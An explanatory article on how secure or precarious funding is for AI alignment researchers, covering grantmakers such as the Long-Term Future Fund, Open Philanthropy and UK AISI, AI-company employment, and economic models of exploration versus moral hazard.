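# Funding security for alignment researchers: unconditional grants, tenure-like independence and their effect on research

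## What is funding security, and how much do alignment researchers have?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it a little more broadly, including avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human control. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a large part of the technical work through their own alignment teams. Outside the companies, most of the money has come from a few rich donors and the organisations that give on their behalf. The largest of these organisations is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments have started funding the field more recently, in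 Britain's case through UK AISI, and universities pay some professors and doctoral students.

Many alignment researchers rely on grants of a year or less, or work for employers who can change what they work on. Some people in the field argue that these researchers should have long, unconditional support, like tenured professors. Others answer that funders could then no longer choose good work or stop bad work. Who is right depends on whether security changes the amount, quality and topics of research.

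### The parts of funding security

Funding security means how long a researcher can count on pay, and how little that pay depends on pleasing a funder or manager. It has four parts: the length of the commitment, the conditions on the work, what renewal depends on, and how much notice the researcher gets before the money stops. The table shows typical terms for six common arrangements, though terms differ between countries and employers.

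| Arrangement | Length | Conditions on the work | What renewal depends on | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month stipend | Six months | Roughly the plan in the application | A new application, and whether the funder still has money | The end date |
| Project grant | Often one to three years | The agreed project, budget and reports | A new proposal, in competition | The end date |
| PhD fellowship | Often three to five years | Progress towards the degree; a supervisor's consent | Periodic review, then nothing after the degree | The end date, known years ahead |
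| Company job | Open-ended | Whatever management decides | Performance and the company's plans | Weeks or months, sometimes none |
| Tenured post | Until retirement | Teaching and administration; free choice of research | No renewal needed | A formal dismissal procedure |
| Basic income | A trial's length, or for life | None | No renewal needed | The end date, if there is one |

Tenure here means a permanent academic post that a university grants after a probation of several years and can end only for serious cause. It protects the professor's salary, but grants usually still pay for students, equipment and computing time, so tenure gives less independence to researchers whose work needs a lot of computing.

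An unconditional grant is money that a funder gives a person without requiring a project, deliverable or result. A basic income is one example, but an unconditional grant can also be short, and a six-month grant is a poor basis for starting on a three-year problem. Funding people, not projects, means choosing researchers for their record and promise and letting them decide what to work on. This removes most conditions on the work, but the funding can still last anywhere from five months to five years.

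Renewal can impose conditions that the grant itself lacks. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a leading source of small grants to individual alignment researchers, took a median of 29 days to answer applications between January 2022 and April 2023. A grantee on a six-month stipend who wanted a second one without a gap would have had to apply by the end of the fifth month. Half of all answers took longer than the median, so a cautious grantee would have applied in the fourth month, and the fund would have had about four months of work to judge. A project that needs a year to show results will look weak at that point, whatever its merits, and the grantee knows this from the start.

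### What would count as an effect on research

Economists who study science distinguish the rate of research (how much people produce) from its direction (which questions they address). A change in funding can affect one without the other. If a physicist gets a permanent post and still publishes three papers a year, but on a different subject, the direction of the research has changed greatly while its rate has stayed the same.

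Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, so many studies also count hit papers, which are among the most cited of their field and year. Some studies use the top 5% and others the top 1%, and a finding at one cut-off may not hold at the other. Another common measure is novelty, meaning how unusual a paper's combination of earlier work or keywords is, based on publication records. A paper scores high if it cites two bodies of work that hardly anyone has cited together, even if it is wrong or useless. Both measures are hard to apply to alignment research because much of it appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that the usual citation databases mostly do not cover.

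Supporters of funding security expect it to produce more exploration, which means trying approaches with an unknown chance of success instead of ones that reliably work moderately well. Sceptics expect moral hazard, the tendency to work less, or on less useful things, when pay no longer depends on results. Counting papers isn't enough to distinguish the two. Researchers who slack will publish less, but those who explore more will fail more often and may also publish less, even while producing more hits. Distinguishing them also requires examining the best papers, the failures and the choice of subject.

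Studies of funding security also have to deal with selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who is in them, especially how they were chosen, rather than from what they received. Suppose a funder gives long grants to the best 20 of 100 applicants. Those 20 will probably outperform the other 80 even if the money changes nothing. The more convincing studies therefore compare people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost, use a lottery, or follow the same people before and after their funding changed.

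### Plenty, collapse and shortage

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, described life on grants at its best in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, would make about $90,000 that year and set his own research agenda. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and the decision usually came in about a month. His grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund associated with effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). He reported that the fund was complaining at the time that it had too few good projects to fund.

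Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received his first grant in late 2019. He estimated that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could get a grant in a few months. Although the fund left the agenda to him, applicants still had to convince a fairly small audience, the fund's managers, that they understood the problem and had a real strategy. According to Wentworth, that usually took an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or a body of public writing. He advised newcomers to write a great deal about why they had chosen their problems.

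*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an account by a software developer in Kagoshima, Japan, who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, partly while working part-time. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. He settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. When the money ended, the Long-Term Future Fund and one other funder turned down his applications. A training camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself while it ran, and he went back to software.

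He blamed himself rather than the funders. His results had not been obviously good enough, his mathematics and machine learning were weak, he had jumped between projects, and he lived far from the people who might have vouched for him. This is consistent with the funders having judged correctly. But in a note he added later, he said his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and a job from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics. One would expect that mistake from somebody who has to impress a funder soon. He also kept some connection to the field. His profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* later pointed readers to projects that he and colleagues were sponsoring through an organisation called Ashgro. Two stories cannot show how common either outcome is, and people for whom independent research works are more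 likely to write guides to it.

Funding then rose and fell sharply. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving on a large scale, but it collapsed with the exchange that November. According to a commenter under a later post by Wentworth, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), FTX had set a low bar and spread its money widely, and the prospect of more had drawn people into the field. The commenter said that after the collapse, some promised grants never arrived, and some organisations that had received their money were afraid to spend it, since a bankrupt company's estate can try to claw back past payments. Other funders replaced part of the lost money, by the same account. None of the four parts of funding security quite covers the risk of losing a grant that has already been paid.

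In a July 2023 post, Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they were short of good projects and people, not money, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He said he was passing on what he had heard in conversation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for his own work at the time, reportedly could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. He suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less.

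The fund's own figures support his account. At the start of July 2023 it held just under $1 million, about a month's spending at that spring's rate. At the end of 2022 it had already raised its bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July it had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. One person who had applied in April wrote twice over the following months and got no answer. Renewals in that period depended only partly on the quality of the last six months' work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives, offered some relief. It expected to distribute $21.29 million in its round for the second half of 2023, including $9.62 million through the newer Lightspeed Grants.

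The shortage reflected a dependence on one donor. Another commenter on Wentworth's post used grant records to count 53 AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, worth over $70 million, and 135 from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth about $5 million. The median grants were $239,000 and $19,000 respectively. The commenter suspected that a known organisation could get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, because both grants take a similar amount of checking. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year.

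A commenter from FAR, a research nonprofit, thought the arrangement unhealthy but credited Open Philanthropy with trying to soften it, for example by paying a final "exit grant" to tide over organisations it stopped supporting. These grants are the closest thing to a notice period in this part of the field, but they go to organisations, and an individual's stipend ordinarily just ends on its set date.

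In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would stop funding several areas of work. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers understood that decision to be based on something other than the projects' expected impact. The cuts fell mostly on neighbouring subjects and largely spared technical alignment, but they showed that grantees in any field could do everything they had promised and still lose their funding because a donor's priorities had changed.

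### The funders in late 2026

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close it in the summer of 2026. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of about $43,000 each. That average grant would support one researcher for a little under six months at the income Wentworth gave for 2021, or for between eight and nine months at the Kagoshima developer's $5,000 a month.

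The average is only a rough guide to how long individuals' grants lasted, because it mixes stipends with events and group projects. The stipends the fund awarded from January 2022 to April 2023 included terms of four months, six months and a year. One of the longer stipends covered half the pay of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical alignment researcher, for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half.

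Alexander Turner returned to the fund for money repeatedly, even though it rated him highly. It gave him $30,000 in 2020, the same amount in 2021, and a 12-month supplement to a university fellowship in 2022, before approving a full year's stipend of $220,000. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed that last grant, disagreed with most of Turner's choices of research direction but supported him because the work was good. The fund was backing Turner almost entirely as a researcher rather than for a particular project, yet it still committed to only a year at a time. Ryan Carey, a researcher in the field, is among those who have argued for longer grants.

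Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it closed because other funders had entered the field and he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. He also wrote that many of the grants that had excited him most, such as grants to individuals, had created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Money was not the reason, and about $3.7 million remained. The managers kept three quarters of it for existing applicants and similar projects and gave the rest to a successor. Many people had come to rely on the fund. As of late 2024, more than two thirds of the trainees in a typical cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, were applying to it. Grantees can lose a source of funding because the people who run it want to do something else, and they have even less influence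 over that than over a donor's opinion.

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team and started with about $1 million. It accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time, and expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. EA Funds wants it to act fast and tolerate failure, reasoning that people who cannot secure money in time will choose a PhD or a safe job instead. Its main aim, however, is to help start new organisations, because EA Funds thinks the field has many ways of training people and too few places for them to work. A researcher who wants a fourth year on the same question may well be eligible, but is unlikely to be the kind of applicant the fund is looking for. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, from Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on donors' behalf, concludes that its evaluation of the old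 fund cannot be carried over to the new one. Giving What We Can also had to remove a second option, the Emerging Challenges Fund, because its manager, Longview Philanthropy, is closing that fund too.

Much of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched in July 2026. Evaluators rank the applications, donors decide which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to support the same project split the cost. Individuals can apply. Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months.

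Donors can join or leave at any time, and their plans for the first round were conditional. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others contributing another $10 million. Moskovitz had tentatively offered about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. A donor can still award a three-year grant, but a platform whose own income is uncertain every quarter can hardly promise to renew it. Someone who applied just after the first deadline, 23 August 2026, would also wait five months for an answer, until around 23 January 2027. To cover such gaps, donors can give people they choose a budget for immediate grants, which the next round may reimburse.

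Public money has so far come as project grants. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, foundations and companies, awarded £27 million to about 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, roughly fourteen times the Long-Term Future Fund's average. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets. These grants therefore fund much more research time than a stipend does, but applicants have to specify in some detail how they will use it.

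They are also hard to plan around. When UK AISI announced the awards in early 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later said on *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, has also been interrupted. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

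The largest single commitment was $160 million, which Coefficient Giving awarded in 2026 to Resolution (formerly Sequent), a new nonprofit that aims to automate part of the theoretical work in alignment. That is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution plans to pay well above university and nonprofit norms, though it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. Its researchers will have well-funded salaries, but Resolution will decide how much freedom they have, and it starts with a single funder.

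Far more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff, who works on philanthropy at the payments company Stripe, estimated in 2026 that new AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

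There are good reasons to discount these figures. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Ransohoff's estimate assumes something nearer 10%, though the contributor allowed that it might also prove far too low. Global health and animal welfare organizations are hoping for the money too. A larger total does not by itself make individual grants longer. In 2021, when Wentworth was writing his one-day applications, the field had plenty of money but stipends were still short.

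### Researchers inside AI companies

An alignment researcher at a large AI company has a salary with no end date, and usually company shares. This pay seems to keep people for a while. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire in 2025 showing that 80% of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Two years is longer than almost any stipend lasts. The figures cover all staff, not just alignment researchers, and many of those who left probably did so for a better offer.

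Alignment researchers employed by companies face a different risk. The company decides which problems get staff and computing power, and it can move a researcher to other work or close a team. It can also review papers before publication and delay or withhold those that touch on its products or secrets. An independent researcher can at least finish the work a grant funds and post the result.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case. The company set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, about ten months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had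 been struggling to get computing power for its work and that safety had lost out to products. The people who stayed kept their jobs but lost control over the direction of the research. Wentworth was in nearly the opposite position in 2021, when he controlled the direction of his research but his income was uncertain.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that companies are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but that independent teams are needed for conceptual and speculative ideas. It said these ideas may not suit any one organisation's plans, and would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working. OpenAI also announced a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, which is about a fifth of the programme's money. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the programme selects.

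Company shares can also give researchers a kind of security that no funder in the field has offered. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff who had been there for at least two years sell back up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each. Ignoring tax and interest, a researcher who reached that limit could live on Wentworth's 2021 income for 22 years and work on anything without applying for funding.

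## Why might secure funding improve research?

The best-developed argument for funding security is that it leads to more exploration, because researchers can afford to try ideas that will probably fail. A researcher who had sold $2 million of Anthropic shares could spend five years on such an idea, while someone on a six-month stipend who tried it could have no income by the end of the year. Supporters also argue that funding security protects work that is hard to measure, frees researchers from having to please a funder or employer, and costs less than it seems to.

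### Exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer should pay someone to explore. The person works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period they can slack off, use a standard method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the standard one, but a success raises its estimated chance above the standard method's. Trying it therefore makes sense only if the person has enough time left to use what they learn.

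For example, suppose the standard approach to an alignment problem succeeds in half of all years. A new approach has a 0.3 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds in 90% of years. Otherwise it succeeds in 10%. Its chance of success in the first year is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the standard approach. But after a success, the probability that the new approach is good rises to about 0.79, and its chance of succeeding in any later year rises to about 0.735.

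The researcher keeps the new approach if the first year succeeds and otherwise returns to the standard one. Each later year then averages 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58 successes. Over T years, trying the new approach yields 0.34 + 0.58(T − 1) successes and staying with the standard one yields 0.5T. The two are equal at three years, so trying the new approach produces more successes on average only if the researcher has more than three years.

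| Funding | Expected successes, trying the new approach | Expected successes, standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Three secure years | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Five secure years | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| Ten secure years | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| Five years, but a failed first year ends the funding | 1.34 | 1.50 |

The last row shows the effect of insecure funding. The researcher can still get five years of funding, but loses the last four if the first year's work fails. The new approach fails more often in its first year, so the standard approach is now the better choice.

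A funder that stops funding researchers who fail ends up with 2.5 successes over five years instead of 2.66, even if it gives the money to someone else. The next researcher faces the same rule and also chooses the standard approach.

That is a loss of only 6%, and it depends on the numbers assumed. If the new approach had less than about a 23% chance of being good, it would not be worth trying even with five secure years. But the table counts all successes equally, and a success with a new approach to alignment may be worth more than another success with a familiar one. If it were worth 1.5 times as much, a funder would want someone to try the new approach even for a single year. A researcher who needed a success to get renewed would still prefer the standard approach, because it offers a 50% chance of keeping their income instead of 34%.

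In Manso's model, the employer cannot see which method the person is using and can pay only for results. Paying for an early success encourages the person to use the standard method, which is more likely to produce one. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success, but pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure.

Sometimes the best contract even pays for early failure, because failing is a sign that the person tried something new. The example above meets one of his two conditions for this, because a failed first year is 1.32 times as likely with the new approach as with the standard one, while two successes in a row are equally likely with either. The other condition is that the new approach takes sufficiently more effort than the standard one.

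Manso found that in some cases no series of short contracts will get people to explore new methods. If each contract pays for success, people choose the standard method, and if it pays for failure, they slack off. A six-month stipend that a funder renews based on the previous six months' work is close to such a series. Manso gives tenure as an example of a commitment that solves the problem, since professors who know they will keep their jobs can try directions that are likely to fail.

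His results, however, support long grants better than unconditional ones. His contract must reward late success, and the employer must tell people promptly how their work is going. The threat of dismissal discourages slacking but also pushes people towards the standard method, so its overall effect depends on whether someone left alone would be more tempted to slack or to play safe. Alignment researchers who have turned down better-paid work are probably more tempted to play safe than to slack, but that is a guess.

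Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to sell at the school, and finding it meant changing several of these choices at once.

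One group received a fixed wage of 50 cents a round, and another received half its profits from every round. A third received nothing for the first ten rounds and half its profits from the last ten. This is a simple version of the contract in the model. Two more groups had the same late-reward contract, but their game ended after ten rounds if their profits were too low. One of them got $2.50 in severance pay if that happened.

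| Pay | Finished at the best location | Tried other locations in the first ten rounds (share of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for late success | about 80% | 82% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 40% | 51% |
| Late reward, with threat of dismissal | 45% | 47% |
| Late reward, with threat of dismissal and severance pay | 65% | 59% |

The threat of dismissal nearly halved the share of people who found the best location, even though their pay was otherwise the same. Severance pay seemed to reverse part of this drop, but that is less certain because the final figures for the last two groups exclude people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at choices after ten rounds, the benefit of severance pay was no longer statistically significant.

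The fixed wage, the closest thing in this experiment to an unconditional grant, did somewhat better than a share of all profits but clearly worse than a reward for late success. People on the fixed wage showed the moral hazard that sceptics expect. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds in the late-reward group, and only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82%.

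But people have little reason to care how a lemonade stand in a game turns out. Alignment researchers on unconditional grants can still hope that a late success will bring them recognition and a better job, so their incentives fall somewhere between the fixed wage and the late reward. The game also lasted only an hour and paid about $24, so it can't show how people would use five years of funding. A study Manso co-wrote on biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a more realistic test.

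### Work that is hard to measure

Employers in Manso's model can recognise a success, but research funders can often see only part of what they want. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what an employer should do when only some parts of a job can be measured.

In one model of pay, a worker divides effort among several tasks and gets a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. Effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the worker puts it where it earns the most. A larger bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. If the employer could measure the other tasks, it could raise the bonuses for those to match. If it can't, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses, even when the worker would respond strongly to incentives and the employer has a good measure of one task.

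One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that these opponents could be right to prefer a flat salary. The result only holds if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If someone would do nothing on a flat salary, a distorted incentive may be better than none.

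A funder might measure how many papers a researcher publishes, but not the work of figuring out whether those papers address the right problem. If grants are renewed mainly on publications, writing papers improves the researcher's chance of renewal. Time spent questioning the whole approach doesn't, and may even reduce that chance if the researcher concludes that the last year's work was a mistake.

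Some people think this problem is especially bad in alignment. One LessWrong commenter criticised a fellowship for PhD students in AI safety for asking applicants for a technical specification of their research. The commenter argued that a funder who wants a new approach to alignment is trying to buy something nobody can specify yet, and that journals, conferences and professors could not judge the results because no academic institution is aimed at the core problems of alignment. In a related discussion, a commenter suggested that funders commit to at least two years of funding and ask for little output. Under this scheme, experienced alignment researchers would judge how an applicant's thinking developed over a year or more, and would value a good argument against an existing idea as much as a new proposal.

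Others saw the PhD itself as a good way to support exploration. One participant in the first discussion quoted a description of it as three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas under a supervisor who does not interfere. The critic doubted that there were many such supervisors. The critic knew, at least slightly, a dozen or so of the professors on a list published by the fellowship's organisers, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. Another reader would have recommended three or four professors from the list, if they agreed in advance to require few or no publications.

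The case for judging by something other than plans and papers is strongest for theoretical work. Much other alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models, which can have specific plans and produce results within weeks. Another LessWrong commenter expected the most useful research to start with someone trying something very simple and getting a surprising result. That would favour many quick experiments, which short project grants can support well enough.

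Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when it cannot measure the main job. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to do personal business during working hours because the commission already gives them a reason to return to selling. An official on a fixed wage has no such reason, so the employer needs rules. This is a better argument for a salaried job with a manager than for an unsupervised stipend.

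They also recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An alignment funder could pay some people for agreed experiments and give others a flat salary for theory. Only the theorists would then need protection from being judged on their output.

### Independence from funders and employers

People who need a funder's next grant may avoid topics and criticisms that the funder dislikes, even if nobody tells them to. This is hard to study because the main evidence would be research that never happened. In alignment, the most public argument about this problem concerned Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

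A LessWrong commenter advised people not to quit a job for one year of Open Philanthropy money, because funding for a second year might depend on whether their work suited the funder's politics and reputation. The commenter thought it would be safer to negotiate two or three years at the start, or to find another funder who would step in. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the organization's career-transition grants were meant to be one-off payments, that most recipients understood this, and that a majority probably found paid work within a year.

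The commenter also claimed, more broadly, that Open Philanthropy refused any policy work that was even slightly right of centre and avoided most things that might embarrass it or Moskovitz. In the commenter's view, it could not state these conditions openly without causing offence, so grantees learned them by losing funding. The commenter admitted to speculating about motives that are hard to observe.

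Oliver Habryka made a similar argument in a podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Habryka had inside knowledge but also a grievance, since he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost Open Philanthropy funding.

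Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled grants on AI governance and policy, posted a detailed reply as lukeprog in late 2024, in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He conceded that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he said the limits were vague and nowhere near as strict as the critics claimed. His team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors and had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions, but in his view it lacked good projects.

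Open Philanthropy's staff said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with the basic premises of its work on global risks. To show that its money did not silence people, lukeprog posted examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. He later withdrew the names of two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

A critic in the same thread accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff tolerated criticism, but thought Good Ventures was much less tolerant. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog rejected that figure, particularly for his own team. Another participant took a position between the two. Donors are entitled to turn down work that conflicts with their values, but when a field depends so heavily on one donor, people need to know what work the donor will not fund before they build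 a career on it.

For technical alignment research, the critics' evidence was weaker. The LessWrong commenter guessed that Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, could no longer get Open Philanthropy money, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood disagreed. The commenter also said that the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, was no longer getting Open Philanthropy money because of a conflict of interest. According to lukeprog, Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again if it needed the money. The clearest exclusions were in related subjects, such as whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures said the areas it stopped funding in 2024 made up less than 5% of its annual giving.

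In the forum discussion of those cuts, Moskovitz said he did not think the abandoned areas had no other donors. He also explained that when he had spoken of wanting to limit his exposure to attacks, he meant attacks from within effective altruism. After a critic described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, he accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

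The strongest version of the complaint no longer applies to Coefficient Giving. In October 2025, shortly before its renaming, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider research on the moral status of AI, and also a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller subjects. Moskovitz has also tentatively offered money through Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which suggests that public criticism does not permanently deter him.

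A weaker version of this claim still seems right. Good Ventures said it would judge the newly reopened subjects case by case, so applicants could not be sure where the limits were, and Coefficient Giving remains the field's largest funder. Cautious applicants therefore have a reason to avoid subjects that might be refused. But the dispute was mostly about policy groups and other organisations, and it offers little direct evidence that technical researchers changed their questions to keep a grant.

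Researchers at AI companies have a similar problem, since a secure salary does not make it easy to criticise their employer. In the discussion of the Good Ventures cuts, one participant praised Google DeepMind's alignment team partly because its members seemed less bound by confidentiality agreements than people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A longer grant only postpones the need to please a funder. Someone with three years of guaranteed money can ignore the funder's tastes for perhaps two, but then has to think about renewal. A tenured professor's salary never comes up for renewal, so tenure protects dissent better than a long grant does. Having several independent funders would also help, even if each gave only short grants.

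### The cost of insecurity

Ryan Carey makes a more practical argument for longer grants. He observed that even capable individuals with strong records usually got about 12 months of funding at a time, while the largest organisations got two to four years. He proposed grants of two to five years. Grantees would write fewer applications, funders would read fewer, and researchers could plan further ahead.

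Longer grants save some individuals only a little time on applications. Wentworth needed about a day for each application in 2021, so replacing five one-year grants with one five-year grant would have saved him about four days. At his income of $90,000 a year, that is worth around $1,600. Organisations with long applications would save more, and so would funders, who have to check every proposal.

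Carey thought the greatest benefit would be career security, which he argued people value more as they get older, especially if they are trying to raise children. Grantmakers may overlook this because they usually have permanent jobs themselves. If he is right, short grants affect who does alignment research as well as what they work on, because such grants favour people who are young, childless or already well off. He gave no figures for how many people leave for this reason, but the argument is plausible. It also fits the case of the Kagoshima developer, who had to save part of his stipend for periods without funding. People on short grants in effect use part of their funding to insure themselves against such gaps.

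Carey also suggested that a stable income may often attract and keep people more cheaply than higher salaries and better offices. Some grantees had applied every year and never been refused, and would probably return any money they didn't need. A funder would lose very little by promising such people several years of funding at once.

The cost of guaranteeing a grant depends on how often the funder would otherwise have refused to renew it. Suppose a researcher would accept $81,000 a year instead of $90,000 in exchange for a five-year guarantee. The lower salary saves the funder $45,000 over the five years. If the funder would otherwise have had a 5% chance of ending the grant at each annual renewal, the guarantee adds about $43,000 in expected spending, calculated at the old salary. The saving roughly offsets this, so the funder gets the benefits of security almost free. For a newcomer with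 a 20% chance of refusal at each renewal, the guarantee would add about $147,000, more than three times the saving.

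## What is lost when researchers need not answer to funders?

A funder that guarantees a newcomer five years of money can't later move some of it to someone else. Sceptics think unconditional support also harms the research. They expect funders to pay for useless work, learn too late which researchers are good, leave beginners without guidance and stay committed to plans that progress in AI has made outdated.

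### Wasted effort

The most familiar objection is moral hazard. Nintil, a blog about how science is organised, describes an extreme version of funding people, in which scientists get all the staff and equipment they need, answer to nobody and keep the money whatever they publish. It warns that this could easily end up wasting resources. The fixed-wage group in Ederer and Manso's experiment showed a mild form of this problem. Economists have looked for the same pattern in professors after tenure.

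Researchers who work hard on questions that don't matter may be a greater danger than idle ones. An idle researcher costs the funder a salary, and colleagues will probably notice, but someone working on an unimportant question can publish for ten years before anyone objects. The risk is especially high in alignment because nobody can yet test whether a method would keep control of an AI system far more capable than people. The Kagoshima developer, who had no manager, blamed himself for jumping between projects. A funder who asked him every few months what each project was for might have stopped him sooner.

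One reply is that reviewers don't know which questions matter either. A commenter called Tsvi argued this under *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (2024), a post by Ryan Kidd and three colleagues at MATS, the training programme. Tsvi had the impression that a couple of years earlier, nearly all alignment experts would have agreed that their own plans wouldn't work and that the field had no settled framework. If so, a reviewer who rejects unusual work as irrelevant is mostly enforcing current opinion.

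That reply is weaker than it seems. Tsvi also thought people could work out by careful argument what any solution would have to address, and so rule out whole classes of research that don't address it. A good reviewer could make such arguments without waiting for results. Uncertainty about what will work is a reason to tolerate many approaches, but some drift is still easy to recognise.

Supporters can also point to people who worked hard without supervision. Nintil's closest real example of the extreme version is Alfred Loomis, who used his Wall Street profits to build the best-equipped laboratory in the United States. But Loomis chose to spend his own fortune on science, whereas a funder has to predict who will behave like him. Less has also been written about rich people who achieved nothing in their private laboratories.

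### Choosing the right people

A funder that guarantees support has to make that prediction before it has seen much work, while one that gives a short grant can see some work first. A guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described the usual offer to newcomers as about six months at 70% of what they could earn in industry, with more money if they did well. The fund kept the pay low mainly to put off people who only wanted the money.

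Checking on a project first doesn't remove the difficulty, because after two years without results a slow project and a failed one can look the same. Nintil compares this to the halting problem in computer science. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Most research funders compromise by paying for a fixed period and then reviewing the work.

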